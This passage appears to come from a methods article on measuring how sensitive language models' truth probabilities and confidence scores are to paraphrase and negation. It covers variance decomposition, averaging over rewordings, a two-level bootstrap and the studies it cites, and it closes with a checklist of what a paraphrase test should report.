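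In 196 pairs, Qwen's surrogate token probability favoured "no" both when the question proposed a label and when it negated that label. For the label "entailment", the average probability was .11 for "the label is entailment" and .42 for "the label is not entailment". Qwen's verbalized confidence more often erred in the opposite direction, favouring "yes" for both. The size and direction of the error therefore depended on the estimator as well as the model.

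Always answering .5 would have given a perfect result on these pairs, so Li and colleagues also checked whether the label with the highest probability was correct. It was correct for 63.8% of the texts with Jev and 56.3% with Qwen's surrogate token probability. Asking about all three labels would also reveal a constant .5, because the probabilities would add up to 1.5 instead of 1.

A test of either paraphrase or negation needs to include both. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they had no paraphrase control. But they asked about the same event in two ways, as "not X" and as "either Y or Z", and Jev's answers differed by .060 on average. That is nearly as large as its average error on negation, so some of the apparent failure of logic may be sensitivity to wording. Testing several paraphrases of both the statement and its negation would show how much.

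## How many paraphrases are needed, and does averaging over them help?

On a large test set, two paraphrases per fact are enough to measure an estimator's average sensitivity to wording. Stabilizing the probability for a single fact takes more paraphrases. Averaging over five to ten independent wordings removes 80% to 90% of the variance due to wording. In most experiments, answers to several rewordings gave better confidence scores than repeated answers to one wording. But averaging can't correct an error that all the wordings share, and it sometimes lowers accuracy.

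### Variance between facts and within facts

Let mᵢ be the mean truth probability of fact i over its wordings, and sᵢ its within-fact spread. If every fact counts equally, the total variance of the truth probabilities is

$$\text{Var}(p) = \underbrace{\text{Var}(m_i)}_{B} + \underbrace{\text{mean}(s_i^2)}_{W}$$

B is the variance between facts and W the average variance within them. The share due to wording is W/(B + W).

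This share depends on which facts the researcher pools. Suppose true statements average .85 and false ones .15, the facts' means have a standard deviation of .10 within each group, and every fact has a within-fact spread of .20. W is then .04. Among the true statements alone, B is .01, so wording accounts for 80% of the variance. Pooling the two groups adds the gap between true and false statements to B, which rises to .1325, and the share falls to 23%. The estimator is equally sensitive to wording in both cases, so researchers do better to report the share separately for true and false statements.

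The measured B is also too high by W/k, because the mean of k paraphrases is inexact. Subtracting W/k corrects this. With eight paraphrases, W/k is .005, half as large as the real B among the true statements.

*Brittlebench* (2026) splits the variance of right and wrong answers in the same way, but adds a third part for differences between repeated runs. It uses only one run per wording, so it can't separate those differences from the effect of wording, and it treats its figure for wording as an upper bound. The trained probe doesn't have this problem because it always gives the same sentence the same score.

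### What an average removes

If the wordings are independent, the average of k truth probabilities has a standard error of s/√k, where s is the within-fact spread. With a spread of .20, averaging over eight paraphrases gives a standard error of .07. The table compares this with two less favourable cases. In the first, the wordings' deviations from the fact's long-run mean have a correlation of .3. In the second, the wordings are independent but share a bias of .15, and the column for this case gives the typical total error.

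| Paraphrases averaged | Independent | Correlation of .3 | Shared bias of .15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | .20 | .20 | .25 |
| 2 | .14 | .16 | .21 |
| 4 | .10 | .14 | .18 |
| 8 | .07 | .12 | .17 |
| 16 | .05 | .12 | .16 |
| No limit | .00 | .11 | .15 |

The middle column follows from the variance of an average of correlated scores:

$$s^2\left(\frac{1}{k} + \frac{k-1}{k}\rho\right)$$

If the paraphrases' effects on the score correlate at ρ = .3, averaging eight of them reduces noise only as much as averaging 2.6 independent ones. Such correlation is likely when a generator writes near-copies, which tend to shift the score in the same direction. Near-copies also make the score look more stable than it is. At ρ = .3, the spread measured among the eight would be about .17 instead of .20.

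Averaging over paraphrases doesn't remove a bias that affects every wording. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) distinguishes errors that shrink with averaging, such as those from the choice of items or prompt wording, from the effects of fixed choices such as the model and the scoring method. To average out those effects, a researcher has to vary those choices too. The same applies to the order of information. Dixon found that moving the evidence affected a model's probabilities more than paraphrasing did, and an average over paraphrases that all keep the same order would still include that effect.

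Whether averaging helps also depends on the metric. For squared error, and therefore for the Brier score, the error of the averaged probability equals the average error of the single wordings minus the variance of their probabilities. Averaging therefore can't do worse than a randomly chosen wording does on average, though it can do worse than the original wording.

AUPRC has no such guarantee. In the invented test set with an AUPRC of .93, 28% of the true statements switched between 1 and 0 while the rest stayed at 1, and every false statement scored .20. Averaging over all the wordings gives the unstable statements .50, which puts them above the false ones and raises the AUPRC to 1. But suppose the false statements had scored .60. A single random wording would still give an AUPRC of .93, while averaging would put all the unstable statements below the false ones:

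$$.72 \times 1 + .28 \times .5 = .86$$

A single faulty paraphrase can also lower an average. The eight Louvre sentences have a mean of .80 but a median of .91, because one wording scored .24.

### The two-level bootstrap

A published AUPRC depends on both the facts in the test set and their wordings. A two-level bootstrap estimates the uncertainty from both:

1. Score every surviving paraphrase of every test fact once and store the scores.
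2. Draw facts at random with replacement until the new test set is as large as the old one. If a fact has a true and a false version, draw them together, which also keeps the prevalence constant.
3. For each drawn fact, pick one of its paraphrases at random. A fact drawn twice gets two separate picks.
4. Compute the AUPRC.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 at least 1,000 times. The standard deviation of the results is the standard error, and the middle 95% of them form an approximate confidence interval.

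Two estimators should be compared on the same facts and paraphrases, with the difference in AUPRC recorded each time. The interval may be too narrow when there are few positive items, as Boyd and colleagues found for the ordinary bootstrap.

Skipping step 2 keeps the facts fixed and gives the set-to-set spread. This version corresponds to Mahaut and colleagues' ten sets. It describes new draws from the existing pool of paraphrases. For new paraphrases from the same generator, the variance would be about k/(k − 1) times as large, where k is the number of paraphrases per fact. This factor is 8/7 with eight paraphrases and 2 with two.

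Ten sets of paraphrases estimate the average AUPRC under rewording fairly well, with an error of about a third of the set-to-set spread. That is usually small enough to reveal a substantial shift in the mean. The spread itself is much harder to estimate precisely, and getting it to within about 10% takes about fifty sets. Ten sets from one pool also don't show how the results would vary with new facts or a different paraphrase generator.

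There is little reason to draw only ten sets of paraphrases. Scoring ten sets one by one takes ten model runs per fact, while scoring the whole pool takes about eight. Once those scores are stored, drawing another thousand sets takes no more model runs.

### More facts or more paraphrases?

For an average score over N facts with k paraphrases each, the variance is

$$\frac{1}{N}\left(B + \frac{W}{k}\right)$$

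More facts reduce both parts, but more paraphrases reduce only the second. If the number of model runs is the only constraint, a researcher with 8,000 runs does best with 8,000 facts and one paraphrase of each. T-REx is close to this case, because templates turn database entries into labelled statements with almost no extra work.

New facts can be expensive when an expert has to write and check them. If a new fact costs as much as c paraphrases, the best number of paraphrases per fact is

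$$k = \sqrt{c\,\frac{W}{B}}$$

With W = .04, B = .01 and c = 10, the formula gives about six paraphrases. It is exact for an average score but only a rough guide for AUPRC.

*Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (2025) applies a similar rule by Miller to repeated runs, adding runs until W/k is much smaller than the variance between items. It estimates the two variances by running 100 questions ten times each. In the example above, eight paraphrases reduce W/k to .005, which is still half of B, so more would help.

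A pilot study can also show how quickly an average settles. *Don't Measure Once* (2026), a study of how often AI search engines mention brands, took random subsets of one to nine runs from ten runs of each query. The same method works for paraphrases, but it makes large subsets look too reliable because they overlap with the full set. The average of nine out of ten wordings typically differs from the average of all ten by a tenth of the within-fact spread, while the average of nine independent wordings typically differs from the long-run mean by a third of that spread.

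Testing more facts doesn't help show whether one particular fact is stable. If that fact's scores across paraphrases are roughly normal, their measured spread is typically off by about half with three paraphrases and by about 27% with eight.

### Agreement across reworded questions

Most tests of averaging concern confidence in generated answers, not truth probabilities for statements given to the model. In an example from *SPUQ* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), GPT-3 gave the wrong answer, with a probability of .92, when asked whether Jay-Z would turn 60 before Kendrick Lamar. Two of four paraphrases produced the opposite answer, so agreement with the original answer was only .50.

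Gao and colleagues combined a model's answers to a question and its rewordings in two ways. One measures how similar the answers to the rewordings are to the original answer. The other averages the model's confidence over all versions of the question, which is the closest equivalent to averaging truth probabilities. They tested five models on four question-answering datasets and report that their method halved the expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy after grouping answers by confidence. The benefit levelled off at about five rewordings.

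This result is only weak evidence for averaging probabilities. Gao and colleagues used 30 examples to choose the best combination of settings, which included the randomness of sampling as well as the wording. For GPT-4 on TruthfulQA, they repeated the selection with five different sets of examples. Each time, the best combination used agreement between answers instead of averaged confidence, and sampled with more randomness than usual.

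Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping from Meaning*, separated the effect of wording from the effect of taking more samples. They sampled a fixed number of answers per question from GPT-3.5 and varied how those answers were divided among paraphrases. They treated greater differences in meaning among the answers as a sign of lower confidence. The table shows how well this measure distinguished correct from incorrect answers on 1,000 questions from each of two datasets.

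| Paraphrases × answers to each | AUROC on TriviaQA | AUROC on Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 × 6 | .790 | .668 |
| 6 × 1 | .849 | .696 |
| 1 × 12 | .835 | .692 |
| 6 × 2 | .864 | .720 |

One answer to each of six wordings did at least as well as twelve answers to a single wording. The benefit of using more wordings depended on the model. On TriviaQA, spreading twelve answers per question over six wordings instead of one raised the AUROC from .792 to .836 for Llama 2-Chat, but only from .875 to .881 for the base model.

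Cox and colleagues conclude that the chat model is more sensitive to wording, partly because paraphrasing accounted for a larger share of its variance. The difference in AUROC is better evidence, because their formula sets this share to .5 whenever a question's answers don't vary at all. A chat model that often gives the same answer could therefore get a higher share without being more sensitive.

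*Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) extends the approach to robots. It rewords an instruction, such as "Pick up the alphabet soup and place it in the basket", in several ways and combines the model's confidence across the rewordings.

Agreement between answers can't expose an error when a model repeats the same mistake, as Tan and colleagues found. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) took three more answers to each of 99 questions, without rewording them, in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*. All three supported the original answer in four of the nine cases where DeepSeek Flash was wrong, and in two of the eight where Claude Sonnet 5 was wrong. Averaging this agreement with the model's verbalized confidence had no reliable benefit for either model.

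They also kept each answer fixed and reworded the request for confidence. The stated confidence changed by .043 to .084 on average, and it crossed a threshold of .8 for 4% to 9% of answers. Averaging over several requests would reduce such changes, but they didn't test this. Some of the change for Sonnet may be random, because they couldn't set its sampling temperature.

### When averaging lowers accuracy

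Yang, Chen and Pitas (2024), in *Just rephrase it!*, asked three small models ten rewordings of each multiple-choice question. They took the most common answer as the model's answer and its share of the ten answers as the model's confidence. For Mistral-7B on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, accuracy fell from .742 to between .525 and .619, depending on the type of rewording.

The rewordings Yang and colleagues used were often loose. One type deliberately added detail, and a question about what first causes chemical changes to food mentioned "enzyme secretion" after rewording. They suspect that some rewordings destroyed the question's meaning.

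With that type of rewording, the AUROC was .847, compared with .741 for the token probabilities of the original question. But the Brier score, which also reflects the lost accuracy, was slightly worse, at .509 instead of .503. (This version of the Brier score adds up the squared errors over all the answer options, so it can exceed 1.) Across the experiments, the Brier score was best with about five rewordings.

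Cox and colleagues found no loss of accuracy from averaging, but they compared it with a single randomly chosen paraphrase, not the original question. This is an easier comparison because, if all paraphrases are harder than the original, accuracy falls equally on both sides.

Faghih and colleagues compared a majority vote over all the wordings with the original wording. The vote was less accurate in 39 of 52 combinations of model and dataset, more accurate in eight and equal in five. Most losses were small, and the largest was 4.7 percentage points. On GSM8K, the vote was more accurate than the average single wording for all 13 models, but more accurate than the original wording for only one. Voting therefore removed much of the variation between wordings, but usually not the average shift in accuracy caused by rewording.

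For factual questions, the vote was over grades such as "correct" and "incorrect". Voting on the answers themselves might work better. For example, if four wordings produce the right answer and five each produce a different wrong one, the majority grade is "incorrect" even though the most common answer is right.

They also had models write their own paraphrases of a question before answering it once. This increased the share of correct answers on SimpleQA for six of seven models, but largely because the models attempted more questions. For GPT-3.5, correct answers rose from 9.2% to 12.3% and wrong answers from 39.5% to 68.2%. Its accuracy on the questions it attempted fell from 19% to 15%.

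Averaging over paraphrases takes modest extra computation for short statements. Gao and colleagues generated all the paraphrases of a question in one request, but the model still had to answer each one. Five rewordings require seven requests instead of one, plus any needed to ask for confidence or check the paraphrases. A user could avoid most of the extra requests by rewording only the statements whose first score is near the threshold, though this would miss confident errors.

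Training is another possible remedy, and it would spare the user the extra requests. *RoParQ* proposes training models to answer paraphrased multiple-choice questions consistently. It has Llama 3.1 8B answer three wordings of each question, with the options in eight different orders, and selects questions that the model gets right in every order for one or two wordings but not for all three. The training targets answers, which can agree even when the probabilities behind them differ. Training for consistent probabilities would also need to reward accuracy, since a model that always gave .5 would be perfectly consistent.

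### Evaluating models with several prompts

Researchers who compare models must also choose how to word the instruction. *State of What Art?* (2024), by Mizrahi and colleagues, recommends averaging a model's results over a large collection of instructions to measure its robustness. For developers choosing a model for a product, it recommends comparing the results each model gets with its own best prompt, since developers can select the prompt.

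The choice of paraphrase can change which model ranks highest. According to *GYROval* (2026), Mizrahi and colleagues found that model rankings from different prompts agreed poorly on 10 of 25 tasks, with an agreement coefficient below .55, where 1 means identical rankings. On 15 tasks, at least two paraphrased prompts produced negatively correlated rankings.

Running every prompt on every question is expensive. PromptEval, a method by Polo and colleagues, estimates the distribution of accuracy across prompts more efficiently.

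If we knew in advance which prompts work well, we would need fewer of them. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared 50 prompts to find which features, such as length, syntax and the role assigned to the model, make models agree when they grade the same texts. Each feature seemed to explain 26% to 48% of the variation in agreement, but grouping the prompts at random explained just as much. Without a reliable rule for picking a good prompt, sampling several is safer.

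Some of the reported sensitivity comes from the scoring method. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, tested seven models with 12 prompt templates. When they scored Gemma-2 on ARC-Challenge by the probabilities of the answer options, its accuracy ranged from .25 to .90, with a standard deviation of .28. When another language model read the written answers and judged them, the standard deviation was .005. (They also report a range of .17 for the judged answers, but 12 values with that standard deviation can span only about .02, so they probably meant .017.)

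An accuracy of .25 is chance level with four options. Gemma-2 could evidently still answer the questions, so the scoring must have failed under some templates.

The objection applies less to single items. Hua and colleagues had people grade the answers to 50 questions from each of six datasets. All 12 templates led to the same grade on 73% of the questions, but rewording the instruction changed whether the answer was right on the other 27%, even with careful grading. Grades also don't show changes in probability, so comparing several estimators on the same paraphrases is a better check for truth probabilities.

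### What to report

A paraphrase test should report:

- the AUPRC on the original wordings and on each paraphrase set, with the mean shift and the set-to-set spread
- the distribution of within-fact spreads, with the formula used and the number of paraphrases per fact
- the worst case, with the number of paraphrases tried
- the prevalence in every set and, for P(I know), whether the labels were updated after rewording
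- the paraphrase generator, its prompt, the filter, and the error rate in a sample checked by people
- the number of facts and sets, and whether the confidence interval covers new facts as well as new wordings
- the results of a control in which the wording stays similar but the meaning changes
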